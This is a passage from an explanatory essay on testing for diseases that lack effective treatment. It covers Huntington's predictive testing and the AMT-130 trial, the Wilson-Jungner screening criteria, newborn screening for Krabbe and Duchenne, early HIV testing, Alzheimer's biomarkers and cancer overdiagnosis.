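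It is hard to say how many of these events the test caused, because Huntington's disease itself brings depression and a raised risk of suicide. PHAROS helps here, since its participants did not know their results. Kayson, Eberly and colleagues found that 35% of them had some event related to psychological distress during the study, including heightened suicide risk in 26% and new depression in 12%. None of the five deaths was a suicide. Each kind of event was more common among people who carried the faulty gene, although they had not been told that they did. A study that simply compared tested carriers with tested non-carriers would therefore blame the test for some distress that the disease, or its first symptoms, had produced. (The 26% is not comparable with Almqvist's 1%, because PHAROS counted much milder events.)

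Later work is less comforting than the Canadian study. A Leiden thesis on predictive testing includes a three-year follow-up from 1997 and a seven-to-ten-year follow-up from 2004. The 2004 paper's title says that researchers had underestimated the test's adverse effects. There is good reason to expect this, since people who are doing badly may stop answering questionnaires, which makes the remaining group look healthier than it is. A carrier who copes well at 30 may also feel differently at 40, when dropping a cup could be the first symptom.

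How the counsellor gives the result also matters a great deal. Hensman Moss and colleagues include an account by a woman whose mother had the disease and who took the test after leaving university in 2018. She had one counselling session before the test and one for the result. Afterwards she felt unsupported, and three months later she learned at a conference that what the clinic had told her about her repeat length and likely age of onset was wrong and out of date. She is still glad she took the test, which made her bring forward her travel and career plans, and she takes part in research. However, she does not think testing would be right for everyone.

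### Is hope the reason?

The low uptake puzzles economists because the test costs little and could improve decisions about work, savings and children. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses the PHAROS data to argue that people refuse the test to stay hopeful.

At each study visit, the investigator rated the signs of disease, and participants separately estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. When the investigator was at least 99% confident that untested participants had Huntington's, those participants put their chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them thought they had no chance. Untested people also acted on their optimism. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who knew they did not. People who did not know their status retired at the same rate as the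 non-carriers, even when their symptoms suggested a risk of 90% or more.

In the model that Oster and colleagues propose, people get pleasure or dread from the future they expect. An untested person can choose what to believe, but must then act accordingly. A person who has taken the test loses that choice. A simplified version of the model shows the trade-off. Let $A$ be the peace of mind that somebody gets from believing they are healthy rather than knowing they are ill. Let $C$ be the cost of living as a healthy person when one is in fact ill, for example by retiring too late, and let $k$ be the trouble of taking the test. A person with risk $p$ who assumes the best loses $pC$ on average. A person who takes the test loses $pA+k$. Testing is therefore better only when

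$$p(C-A)>k$$

If peace of mind is worth more than good planning, $A$ exceeds $C$ and the person should refuse even a free test. If $C=10$, $A=8$ and $k=1$, testing is worthwhile only when the risk rises above 50%, the starting risk for a person with an affected parent. This matches the PHAROS data, in which people often asked for the test after their symptoms changed. In the ordinary theory of the value of information, people who are already almost certain gain little from a test. Yet Oster and colleagues estimate that as many as half of people at risk will eventually take it to confirm what they already know from their symptoms. They may also have practical motives, since a confirmed diagnosis can help them get care or stop working.

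Money and access are the obvious alternative explanations for low uptake. Baig and colleagues list several possible barriers, including travel, missed work and the financial consequences of a bad result. The National Health Service removes most of the direct cost, and 23 centres is a lot for a rare disease, yet more than 80% of British people at risk had not taken the test. The untested share was higher still in PHAROS. Oster and colleagues put lifetime uptake in such populations at 5 to 10%, so American costs and insurance may explain some of the difference, although the two estimates use different methods. Americans have reason to worry about insurance, because federal law stops health insurers from using genetic results but not life or long-term care insurers. But fear of insurers does not explain why somebody with obvious symptoms would tell a researcher in confidence that they were probably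 fine.

Brain damage might explain this optimism. Huntington's disease can make patients unaware of their own symptoms, as the title of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* indicates. That paper discusses the work of Oster and colleagues. A man who cannot notice that his hands are jerking is not choosing to be optimistic. A simpler possibility is that participants did not know they had symptoms, because the investigators did not tell them their ratings and somebody with no medical training may not recognise an early sign. Both explanations weaken the most striking figures, which come from people who were already ill.

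They explain much less of the behaviour of people without symptoms, and the participants' own statements support Oster and colleagues here. Two-thirds of the decliners said that they could not undo the knowledge, which is the drawback of testing in the model. *Living at Risk* (Quaid, Sims and Swenson, 2008) identified preserving hope and hiding the risk from other people as the two main themes in interviews with PHAROS participants. The second theme fits a fear of stigma or of losing a job. The lack of a treatment matters under every explanation, because a test can then prevent only losses from bad planning, which keeps $C$ small. Hope is probably a large part of why people decline the test, but PHAROS cannot show how large, because it enrolled only people who had already decided against it.

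### The wait for a treatment

The first drug that might slow the disease is now before regulators. AMT-130 is a gene therapy from the Dutch company uniQure. Surgeons deliver it once, directly into the brain, using a harmless virus that carries genetic material to block production of both the faulty and normal forms of the huntingtin protein.

When uniQure applied for approval in September, it described two small trials (uniQure, 2026). A randomised study in the United States included 26 people, 10 of whom had sham surgery, and a European study included 13 people and had no control group. Four of the sham patients received the drug after about a year, which left too few untreated patients for a long comparison. The company therefore drew its comparison group from Enroll-HD, a registry that follows people from Huntington's families over many years. It used propensity scores, a statistical method,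 to select or weight untreated people so that they resembled the treated ones at the start.

In late September uniQure (2026) published new results for the high dose. The composite scale combines movement, thinking and daily functioning. The functional scale covers only everyday abilities such as working and handling money.

| Time after surgery | Scale | Patients treated | Change, treated | Change, registry controls | Slowing | p-value |
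|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Composite | 15 | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 |
| 3 years | Functional | 15 | −0.27 | −0.82 | 67% | 0.011 |
| 4 years | Composite | 12 | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |
| 4 years | Functional | 12 | −0.37 | −0.94 | 61% | 0.008 |

The four-year result on the composite scale, the main measure, was not statistically significant. It is also odd, because the treated patients seem to have declined faster than the controls between the third and fourth years. Their average fell by 0.62 points, while the controls' fell by only 0.22. Comparing 15 patients with 12 may explain part of this. But the controls had been losing nearly half a point a year, and Huntington's does not usually slow down.

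The company blames the registry. By the fourth year 53% of the control data were missing, and the people who had dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who stayed. That may have left unusually healthy controls, which would make the drug look less effective than it is. With an older version of the registry data, the slowing at four years was 54%. This explanation is plausible, but the company ran that comparison after seeing the results, and the missing data are also a reason not to rely on the registry at all. *AMT-130 at Four Years*, an article on HDBuzz, a news site that scientists write for Huntington's families, called the results hopeful and advised caution about the 44% figure. *UniQure tumbles with latest data for Huntington's gene therapy* (Bell, 2026) reported that the company lost about a billion dollars in market value the day the results came out.

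The drug also has risks. Five high-dose patients had serious inflammation of the nervous system, and all five recovered. One low-dose patient died by suicide about five years after treatment, and the investigator judged the death unrelated to the drug.

In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seemed to want more evidence than the existing trials could provide, but in June it agreed to consider the three-year data. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, connects the reversal with the departure of two senior officials. According to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, the agency accepted the application in November and set a target decision date of 1 May 2027. It may first ask outside experts to discuss the evidence in public. UniQure is also preparing a trial of about 200 people, a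 third of whom will receive standard care, which should give a much clearer answer after three years. The application was still under review in late November, when HDBuzz's *November 2026* (2026) also reported that Skyhawk Therapeutics had extended to the United States the trial of SKY-0515, a daily pill that also lowers huntingtin.

If AMT-130 works, the diagnosis will have helped produce the treatment, 33 years or more after the discovery of the gene. Nobody could have designed a drug to silence huntingtin without knowing the gene's sequence. Large genetic studies of patients have since found other genes, several involved in DNA repair, that affect when symptoms begin, and drug developers are now interested in those too. The registry made it possible to interpret a trial with few controls, though not very well. A person taking the test in 1993 could not have counted on any of these benefits.

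### How testing may change

An effective drug would give people a much stronger reason to be tested, especially if it worked before symptoms began. Future trials are likely to recruit healthy carriers, who will have to learn their status to take part. Anderson and colleagues warn people against taking the test only to join a trial, because the experimental drug may not help them and they can't unlearn the result.

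The test is excellent at separating 20 repeats from 45 but less reliable near the boundaries between risk categories. Hensman Moss and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,326 results from local laboratories with measurements at a central one. The repeat counts differed in 51% of cases, and by more than the accepted margin of error in 13.3%. The correction moved 36 people from "may develop the disease" to "will develop it", and 11 people the other way. Most of these errors came from misreading the results, so laboratories could prevent many of them by following existing guidelines.

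Hensman Moss and colleagues propose a second step for anyone with 35 to 42 repeats: the laboratory would read the DNA sequence around the repeat as well as estimate its length. Some rare variants there have large effects, and one brings symptoms forward by an average of 29 years in people with 36 to 39 repeats. They advise against adding scores that combine many genes with small effects, because such scores are not yet accurate enough to be useful to an individual.

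Hospitals increasingly sequence patients' whole genomes for other reasons, so some people will soon learn about their risk of Huntington's without having asked. Around one person in 700 carries a repeat length at which the disease is possible but not certain. Those who learn this from sequencing may have no family history of the disease and no counselling before they get their results. The protocol was designed for people who know the disease, have thought about the test and can still decline it.

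## When do health systems look for diseases they cannot yet treat?

People in Huntington's families already know about the disease and decide for themselves whether to take the test. In screening, a health service offers a test to people who feel well and haven't asked for it, or tests nearly every newborn, so someone has to decide beforehand which diseases are worth looking for. Most health authorities start from ten criteria from 1968. One is that a treatment exists, but authorities have sometimes screened for diseases that had no treatment or only a poor one.

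### The ten criteria

The World Health Organization commissioned the criteria from Max Wilson, a medical officer at the British Ministry of Health, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, proposed these conditions for a screening programme, given here in paraphrase:

1. The disease is an important health problem.
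2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. There are facilities to diagnose and treat the people it finds.
4. The disease has a hidden or early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The public finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops, including how it passes from the hidden stage to the obvious one.
8. Doctors agree on whom to treat.
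9. The cost, including diagnosis and treatment, is reasonable compared with other medical spending.
10. Screening continues over time and is not a single campaign.

They thought the second was perhaps the most important. A doctor owes a sick patient whatever treatment the profession accepts, even if it is unproven. But someone who feels well has not come for help. If early treatment does not improve their outlook, telling them about the disease does not benefit them and may harm them. In one of their examples, chest X-rays found lung cancer before patients had symptoms, but in at least one survey those patients lived little longer than patients whose tumours doctors found later.

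Wilson and Jungner also worried that belief in early treatment could prevent the trials needed to test it. Once most doctors believe that early treatment works, they consider it unethical to withhold it from half the patients in a randomised trial. Wilson and Jungner feared that this would happen with mildly raised blood pressure, so they wanted the trials to come first and saw no case for alerting people with borderline results until then.

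In *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, Schielen (2025) traces most of the criteria to American lists from the 1950s and finds some version of the demand for a treatment in every list he compares. A list that Levin published in 1955 required both a treatment and follow-up care, but allowed screening to begin without enough clinics if the community might be willing to provide them.

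Many people have revised the criteria since. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues) found more than 50 lists, and *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) merged 41 sets into 12 principles. One of the 12 still requires a course of action that changes the disease and improves outcomes. Genetics led to the main loosening of the criteria. Some newer lists count it as a benefit if screening gives information that helps relatives or helps parents decide about later pregnancies.

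The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* counts benefits to relatives but rules out a programme if the person screened has no prospect of benefit. It also allows some screening that provides only information, such as testing for Down's syndrome in pregnancy. The two rules can be reconciled because a pregnant woman can use the information herself, while a newborn cannot. The committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) repeats the requirement for an effective treatment.

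### Four diseases of newborns

Phenylketonuria fits the criteria almost perfectly. Babies with this rare inherited condition cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, and its build-up damages the brain. A special diet prevents most of the damage if it starts within weeks of birth. Doctors had shown in the 1950s that the diet helped, and Robert Guthrie's cheap blood test followed in the early 1960s, so treatment came before mass testing. Currier (2022), in *Newborn Screening Is on a Collision Course with Public Health Ethics*, argues that only a serious, urgent and treatable disease justifies testing babies without their parents' formal consent. Even here, screening also found some babies with a milder condition, and doctors had to learn that these babies did not need such a strict diet.

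Krabbe disease, a harder case, destroys the insulation around nerves, and the infantile form usually kills before the age of two. A transplant of blood stem cells can slow it, but only if doctors perform it before symptoms appear, in about the first month of life. Early transplant results looked very good. New York began screening newborns in 2006 after pressure from parents, according to *Newborn Screening for Lysosomal Disease*. Currier reports the results of the first eight years of screening.

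| Stage | Infants |
|---|---|
| Tested | 2,090,910 |
| Retested to confirm low enzyme activity | 10,199 |
| Given a genetic test | 620 |
| Referred to specialists | 348 |
| Found to be at high risk | 14 |
| Confirmed with the early infantile form | 5 |
| Given a transplant | 4 |
| Survived the transplant | 2 |

Of the 348 children referred, 5 (1.4%) had the disease the programme was looking for. Four of them received transplants, and two survived. The fifth child's family declined the transplant, and the child died. Melissa Wasserstein and colleagues reported in 2016 that both survivors had moderate to severe developmental delays. Another 46 children had no symptoms but were at moderate or high risk of a later-onset form, and nobody could tell their parents whether or when it would begin.

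The test has since improved. Psychosine, a toxic substance that builds up in Krabbe disease, is much higher in babies with the infantile form. *Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease* (Matern, Basheeruddin and colleagues, 2024) collected results for more than 2.7 million newborns from seven states that measure psychosine, and found that reporting only babies with raised levels would remove almost all the false positives. Nine of the 11 babies with the infantile form had transplants, as did two with a slightly later form. Of the 11 children who had transplants, 10 were alive at the time of the report.

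These survival results are encouraging. However, according to *Pediatrician involvement in communicating positive newborn screening results for Krabbe disease*, damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord continues after a transplant, and no other available treatment changes the course of the disease. The US advisory committee on newborn screening declined to recommend screening for Krabbe in 2009 and again, on a tied vote, in 2023. The government added the infantile form to its recommended list in 2024. As in the earlier example with the weaker treatment, better specificity strengthened the case for testing, although the treatment had hardly changed.

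The American government added spinal muscular atrophy to its screening list in 2018, after regulators approved the first drug for it, nusinersen, in December 2016. This inherited disease kills the nerve cells that control muscles, and before the drug, babies with the most severe form usually died before they turned two. In the NURTURE trial, doctors gave nusinersen to 25 babies who had the genetic fault but no symptoms. At a median age of nearly three, all were alive without permanent ventilation and 22 could walk unaided.

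Britain had access to the same results but moved more slowly, largely because of doubts about cost-effectiveness. The UK National Screening Committee's *Progress made on plans to evaluate SMA newborn screening* (2025) describes a plan to model the effects of screening and trial it in the health service. BioNews' *SMA newborn screening to be trialled across England* reports that Scotland added the test in March 2026 and that England will trial it.

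The two countries disagree more sharply about Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which mostly affects boys, weakens their muscles and shortens their lives. The US health department added it to its list of recommended newborn screenings in December 2025, along with metachromatic leukodystrophy (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Adds Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy, Metachromatic Leukodystrophy to Newborn Screenings*, 2025). Metachromatic leukodystrophy has a gene therapy that works best before symptoms appear, but the evidence for treating Duchenne that early is much weaker. The only gene therapy approved for Duchenne at the time was for children aged four and over.

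The government also reached this decision in an unusual way. It closed the advisory committee after the committee had received a review of the evidence but before it made a recommendation. Officials then asked for public comments. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration's *Addition of Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy to the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel* (2025), 366 of 379 responses supported screening. Opponents pointed to false positives, the cost to laboratories and the lack of data showing that treatment helps newborns. The agency conceded that researchers still had to establish the best time to start treatment, but said that an early diagnosis would let doctors monitor a child and treat him before he lost much strength. The 97% support is weak evidence on these medical questions, because families and clinicians with a strong interest are the most likely to write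 in.

Each American state decides which diseases to screen newborns for, and *From molecular correction to functional rescue* reports that only a few had working Duchenne programmes when the decision came. Britain does not screen for Duchenne. The UK National Screening Committee's *Duchenne muscular dystrophy* gives three reasons: no reliable test for newborns, too little evidence that early treatment improves long-term health, and too little evidence of wider benefits such as reproductive choices. This position is based on a review finished in 2022, before the gene therapy arrived, and the next review was due in 2025 or 2026.

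### Can a diagnosis help the family if it cannot help the child?

Wales screened newborn boys for Duchenne muscular dystrophy from 1990 to 2011, mainly to help families, although no treatment could do much about the disease. Parents could decline the test. In 21 years, the programme tested about 343,000 boys and found 56 with the disease, but missed 13 others.

Without screening, doctors usually diagnose Duchenne at about four or five, often after the parents have spent a year or more asking why their son keeps falling over. By then they may have had a second son with the same disease. An early diagnosis lets the parents have the mother tested before deciding about another pregnancy. They can also move to a house without stairs or plan their finances. In the American consultation, families who had one affected son said that knowing the signs had helped them prepare for and treat the next.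 The benefit for later children is limited, because in about a third of cases the mother does not carry the faulty gene and their risk is low.

Evelyn Parsons and colleagues studied the Welsh families and found no lasting harm to the relationship between mothers and babies. Some parents used prenatal diagnosis in later pregnancies. The programme was optional, though, so the families had at least some say in whether to know. Affected families also strongly support screening for Krabbe disease. In *Family Attitudes regarding Newborn Screening for Krabbe Disease*, 165 of 170 respondents wanted screening in every US state. Most had a relative who was diagnosed after symptoms appeared, so they knew the consequences of a late diagnosis. Very few had received an alarming result about a child who then stayed well.

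Between 1972 and 1974, Sweden screened 200,000 newborns for alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited condition that can damage the liver and, especially in smokers, the lungs. Doctors could advise parents to keep the child away from smoke, but had no drug to offer. The programme ended because the news distressed many parents, some of them for years. Yet at about 18, fewer of the diagnosed children smoked than others their age. It is easy to misjudge such a programme from a short study, because the harm came almost at once but the benefit took nearly two decades to appear.

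A more basic objection is that a test done for other people can harm the child. Parents may treat a healthy baby as ill, and the child loses the choice of whether to be tested, which the Huntington's rules protect by ruling out tests on minors. Currier describes a related unfairness in screening for X-linked adrenoleukodystrophy, which can destroy boys' brains in childhood but rarely affects girls before adulthood. Most American programmes test both sexes, so some girls get worrying results from screening that mainly helps boys. The Dutch programme counts X chromosomes first and continues only with boys.

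He also objects to what happens after screening for Pompe disease, another inherited muscle disorder. About 28% of cases begin in infancy. For the rest, doctors disagree on which tests to order or when to treat, so in his view the babies join a clinical trial without anyone's consent. Screening does benefit families, but most of the benefits would remain if it happened a few weeks later. Where nothing urgent can be done for the baby, a doctor could explain the test at an early check-up and let the parents decide. That would reach fewer families, but this seems acceptable if it gives parents a choice.

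### HIV: protecting other people first

According to Wilson and Jungner's history of screening, health services first used mass chest X-rays for tuberculosis mainly to stop its spread, and only secondarily to prolong patients' lives. In the 1980s, health services tested for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, for the same main reason.

American regulators licensed the first HIV antibody test on 2 March 1985, and blood banks began using it almost immediately. By then, thousands of Americans had caught the virus from transfusions or from clotting products made from donated blood. Doctors could not yet treat the infection, but blood banks could discard suspect donations. If infecting a patient is 10,000 times worse than wasting a donation, it is worth discarding any donation with more than about a 0.01% chance of being infected. Most positive results on the first test came from uninfected donors,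 but that hardly mattered for deciding which blood to discard.

Blood centres needed a second, more specific test before telling donors they were infected. Health officials also feared that people at high risk would give blood just to get a free test, and that some would donate soon after infection, before their antibodies were detectable. The government therefore paid for separate test sites, many of them anonymous.

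People disagreed bitterly about whether individuals should use those sites. Gay Men's Health Crisis, a New York support organisation, advised against it. People who tested positive could lose their jobs, insurance or homes, and there was no treatment. On this view, the result should not change what anyone did either, because the safer-sex advice was the same for everybody. Many public health officials replied that people who knew they were infected would take more care to protect their partners. Women could also use the result when deciding about pregnancy.

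Later evidence partly supported the officials. In a 1999 meta-analysis of 27 studies, Lance Weinhardt and colleagues found that people who tested positive, and couples with one infected partner, reduced unprotected sex more than untested people did, but people who tested negative did not. So testing protected other people in this case too, although the person tested bore most of the risk of discrimination. Confidentiality and anonymous testing reduced that risk when medicine could not yet offer much in return.

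The first treatment was AZT, a drug chemists had made in the 1960s hoping to treat cancer. In a 1986 trial of 282 people who were already ill, 19 died on placebo and 1 on AZT, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Regulators approved the drug in March 1987. Two years later, an American trial found that AZT also slowed progression in infected people who had no symptoms but whose immune cell counts were falling. Doctors were also learning to prevent the pneumonia that killed many patients. These advances gave people who felt healthy a medical reason to be tested, and Gay Men's Health Crisis changed its advice in 1989.

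The benefit of early AZT turned out to be smaller than it had seemed. The Concorde trial, published in 1994, compared immediate with delayed treatment in 1,749 people without symptoms. After three years, 92% of the immediate group and 94% of the delayed group were alive, a difference that chance could explain. The immediate group had higher counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, but did not live longer. This result seems to justify Wilson and Jungner's demand for a trial before treating people without symptoms.

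Effective treatment for HIV came in 1996, when doctors began combining three drugs, including the new protease inhibitors. The US death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997. Many people who had tested positive in the spring of 1985 died during the 11 years before this treatment arrived.

### Alzheimer's disease: a test before symptoms

Alzheimer's disease is now at a similar stage, though it isn't infectious, so a diagnosis doesn't help protect others from infection. Two proteins build up in the brain, amyloid between the nerve cells and tau inside them. Amyloid can start building up 15 or 20 years before memory fails. Biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease such as amyloid on a brain scan, can now reveal these changes in people who feel well.

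The e4 variant of the gene APOE makes Alzheimer's more likely but not certain. The REVEAL trial tested how people respond to learning whether they have it. Robert Green and colleagues, who published the main results in 2009, recruited 162 healthy adults with an affected parent. They counselled everyone and told 111 of them their result, but not the other 51. Over the following year, the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test. Among those who learned their result, people with e4 were slightly more distressed about the test than people without it.

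REVEAL's participants were volunteers, and the investigators excluded people with severe anxiety or depression, so the result has the same weakness as the reassuring Canadian study of Huntington's disease. It also concerns mood, and knowledge can do other kinds of harm. In a separate 2014 study, Tara Lineweaver and colleagues tested the memory of 144 healthy older adults. Those who knew they carried e4 rated their memory lower and did worse on a memory test than carriers who did not know.

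REVEAL participants who learned they had e4 were more likely than the others to change their diet, exercise or supplements, and nearly six times as likely to have changed their long-term care insurance. Changing insurance could be useful even if no lifestyle change prevents the disease, but insurers would lose money if only people at high risk bought policies.

Blood tests have made the biological changes of Alzheimer's disease much easier to find. In May 2025, American regulators cleared the first such test, which compares a form of tau called pTau217 with a form of amyloid. It is for people aged 55 and over who already have symptoms. In the study behind the decision, about 92% of positive results and 97% of negative ones agreed with a brain scan or spinal fluid test, though nearly a fifth of patients got no clear result. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el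 terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) describes a newer pTau217 test from Roche and Lilly, also for patients with cognitive impairment.

These figures would not hold for healthy people, because fewer of them have amyloid. If a test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, 90% of its positive results are correct in a memory clinic where half the patients have amyloid, but only 69% are correct in a healthy group where 20% do. Even a correct positive does not mean that the person will develop dementia, since many people with amyloid die of something else first. Ron Brookmeyer and Nada Abdalla estimated in 2018 that a 65-year-old woman with amyloid but no other signs has about a 29% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia.

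Two groups that define Alzheimer's disease differently agree that doctors should not routinely test people without symptoms. The Alzheimer's Association's 2024 criteria define the disease by its biology, so a person with enough amyloid has it even without symptoms. An international group reserves the diagnosis for people with symptoms and would call the same person "at risk", a difference that could affect the person's insurance and how they see themselves. The 2024 criteria advise against testing people without symptoms outside research, and the association's 2025 guideline on blood tests covers only patients with cognitive impairment in specialist care.

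The advice could change if treatment before symptoms worked. Two antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slow decline in people with early symptoms. In lecanemab's main trial, the difference after 18 months was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Diranersen, which blocks production of the protein tau, may do better. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that people on the best dose declined 38% less over 96 weeks than people who had started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same scale. These are interim results from a mid-stage trial, and the participants already had symptoms.

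Trials in symptom-free people have mostly disappointed:

| Drug | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Umibecestat | Healthy people at high genetic risk | Stopped in 2019 because treated people did worse on memory and thinking tests |
| Crenezumab | 252 members of Colombian families, most with a gene for early-onset disease | No significant benefit, reported in 2022 |
| Solanezumab | 1,169 healthy older people with amyloid | No slowing of decline after four and a half years, reported in 2023 |
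| Gantenerumab | People with genes for early-onset disease | Risk of symptoms about halved in the 22 treated longest, reported in 2025 |
| Donanemab | Healthy older people with a positive blood test | Still under way in September 2026 |

The gantenerumab result is the most encouraging, but it comes from very few people, and the long extension had no placebo group. Donanemab clears amyloid much more thoroughly than solanezumab did, so its trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, is a better test of whether early removal helps. Until its results are available, a healthy person who tests positive for amyloid has no proven drug.

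### Did detection speed up treatment?

Biomarkers clearly make some trials possible. To recruit for the solanezumab trial, researchers scanned 4,486 healthy people and found raised amyloid in 1,323, or 29%. Suppose they had skipped the scans and enrolled everybody. Only 29% could have benefited, so the average effect would have been 29% as large. The number of people a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the effect it is looking for. If a drug has effect $d$ in people with amyloid, who make up a share $f$ of the participants, then

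$$n\propto\frac{1}{(fd)^2}$$

With $f=0.29$, the trial would need about 12 times as many participants, assuming their scores vary equally widely. Scanning therefore saves a great deal even though most people scanned cannot take part, and a blood test makes screening cheaper. Biomarkers also help in trials of people with symptoms. In two large trials of an earlier antibody, bapineuzumab, more than a third of the scanned participants without e4 had little amyloid in their brains, so the drug had almost nothing to remove.

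A biomarker is less reliable as a measure of whether a treatment works. Higher CD4 counts did not lead to longer survival in the Concorde trial, and several Alzheimer's drugs have lowered amyloid without helping patients. HIV researchers later found a better measure, viral load (the amount of virus in the blood), which shows within weeks whether a drug combination is working. Measuring viral load probably did more than the antibody test to speed up the arrival of good treatment.

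The antibody test still helped, because it let researchers find infected people early and follow them for years. But the drugs came from knowledge of the virus, including the enzymes it needs to copy itself, and from a great deal of money and political pressure. Treatments for phenylketonuria and spinal muscular atrophy came before mass screening. New York has screened newborns for Krabbe disease for 20 years, and transplantation is still the only treatment. The programme has produced better tests and faster referral, and *Consensus guidelines for newborn screening, diagnosis and treatment of infantile Krabbe disease* suggests that outcomes may improve if treatment starts before 30 days of life. We can't know what would have happened without the tests, but in these cases detection seems to have sped up the testing and use of treatments more than their discovery.

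Research rarely requires testing everybody. The decisive AZT trial had 282 participants, and the solanezumab trial needed to scan only a few thousand volunteers. Rare diseases of infancy are the exception, because most affected babies have no family history and only mass testing can find enough of them before symptoms begin. When no good treatment exists, a health service can run this testing as a study, with the parents' consent and a plan to compare outcomes, as Wilson and Jungner wanted. Doctors can then check whether the testing helps before they become too sure of the answer to study it.

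## How can finding more cancers leave patients worse off?

Doctors can cure many cancers if they find them early enough, so cancer screening usually meets the requirement that a treatment exist, which screening for Krabbe disease and Duchenne struggled to meet. But screening also leads to overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death, and patients can lose a thyroid, part of a lung or sexual function to treatment they didn't need. Overdiagnosis is easy to miss because it raises the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, the figure people most often use to judge cancer care.

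### How survival can rise while nobody lives longer

In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, who was running for US president, said that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in America and would have been 44% in England. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* attributes this gap to screening, which was available in the United States but not in Britain. Death rates from prostate cancer were almost the same in the two countries.

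Part of the explanation is lead-time bias. Survival is measured from diagnosis to death, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if the date of death stays the same. Suppose 100 men would all be diagnosed at 67, when they notice symptoms, and die at 70. Their five-year survival rate is 0%. Now suppose a screening test finds all 100 cancers at 63, but the treatment does not work and the men still die at 70. Their five-year survival rate is now 100%, although none of them lives longer and each spends four more years knowing that he has cancer.

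Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours stay detectable for longer. Suppose 100 people a year develop a fast tumour, which a scan can find for one year before symptoms start and which kills two years after that. Another 100 develop a slow tumour, which a scan can find for four years before symptoms start and which patients survive for at least ten years after that. Among patients who go to a doctor with symptoms, five-year survival is 50%. If everybody had a scan on the same day, the scans would find 100 fast tumours and 400 slow ones. Five-year survival in this group would be 80%, even without treatment. Comparing patients found by screening with other patients therefore makes screening look better than it is.

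Overdiagnosis can have a larger effect than either. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis*, give the example of 100 lung cancer patients, 20 of whom survive for five years. Screening then adds 25 people whose cancers would never have harmed them. All 25 survive, so five-year survival rises from 20% to 36% (45 out of 125), even though the number of deaths is still 80.

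Such figures can influence policy. England's long-term health plan promised that 55,000 more people a year would survive cancer for at least five years. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* objects that earlier diagnosis lengthens survival after diagnosis whether or not it delays anyone's death. Researchers can avoid all these biases by comparing deaths among everyone offered screening, including those who never get cancer, with deaths in a similar group not offered it.

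### A correct diagnosis that nobody needed

People often confuse overdiagnosis with false positives. In a large European trial of prostate screening, only 24% of the biopsies that followed a positive blood test found cancer. This mostly shows how common false positives were, though The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* takes it as a sign of overdiagnosis. The men whose biopsies found nothing had a false alarm, an unpleasant procedure and then, usually, reassurance. Only men whose biopsies found cancer could have been overdiagnosed.

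A better test can reduce false positives and a second test can correct them, but neither helps much with overdiagnosis, because the pathologist's diagnosis of cancer is correct. A test could have a positive predictive value of 100% and still mostly find cancers that would never have harmed the patient. In calculating the treatment threshold, overdiagnosed patients count as healthy, because treatment can harm them but not help them.

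Doctors can rarely tell which patients have been overdiagnosed. If a patient is well ten years after a surgeon removes her tumour, the operation may have saved her life or been pointless. Overdiagnosis is certain only when a patient goes untreated and dies of something else without ever having symptoms of the cancer. It is easier to see in a population. If screening finds dangerous cancers early, a rise in early-stage diagnoses should lead to a fall in late-stage ones. If late-stage diagnoses instead stay the same for many years, screening is probably finding cancers that would never have progressed.

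### Neuroblastoma in infants

Neuroblastoma, a tumour of the developing nervous system, once seemed to be the only childhood cancer suitable for screening. About 90% of children with symptoms have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, so a test needs only a urine sample. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that doctors cure about 90% of children who become ill before the age of 18 months. Older children do much worse, and their cancer has often spread by the time a doctor sees them. It was reasonable to think that testing babies would catch the deadly cases while they were still curable.

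Kyoto began testing six-month-old babies for neuroblastoma in 1973. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) describes a 1984 report that survival among the city's patients had risen from 17.1% to 72.2% since testing began. Children's doctors understandably found this persuasive. Japan extended testing nationwide in the mid-1980s, and by 1997 it was testing 1.04 million infants a year, or 87% of the country's infants (*Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*).

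But many neuroblastomas in infants shrink and disappear without treatment. The test was finding many of these tumours, and the babies who had them survived. By 1995 Japan had tested five million children, and researchers still did not know whether this prevented any deaths. Estève, Parker and colleagues (1995), in *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?*, thought testing at six months clearly caused heavy overdiagnosis. They estimated that tests at 12 and 18 months might do less harm, but would not reduce deaths by much more than 25%. To find out, a trial would need to recruit half a million children a year for five to seven years, and follow an equal number of untested children.

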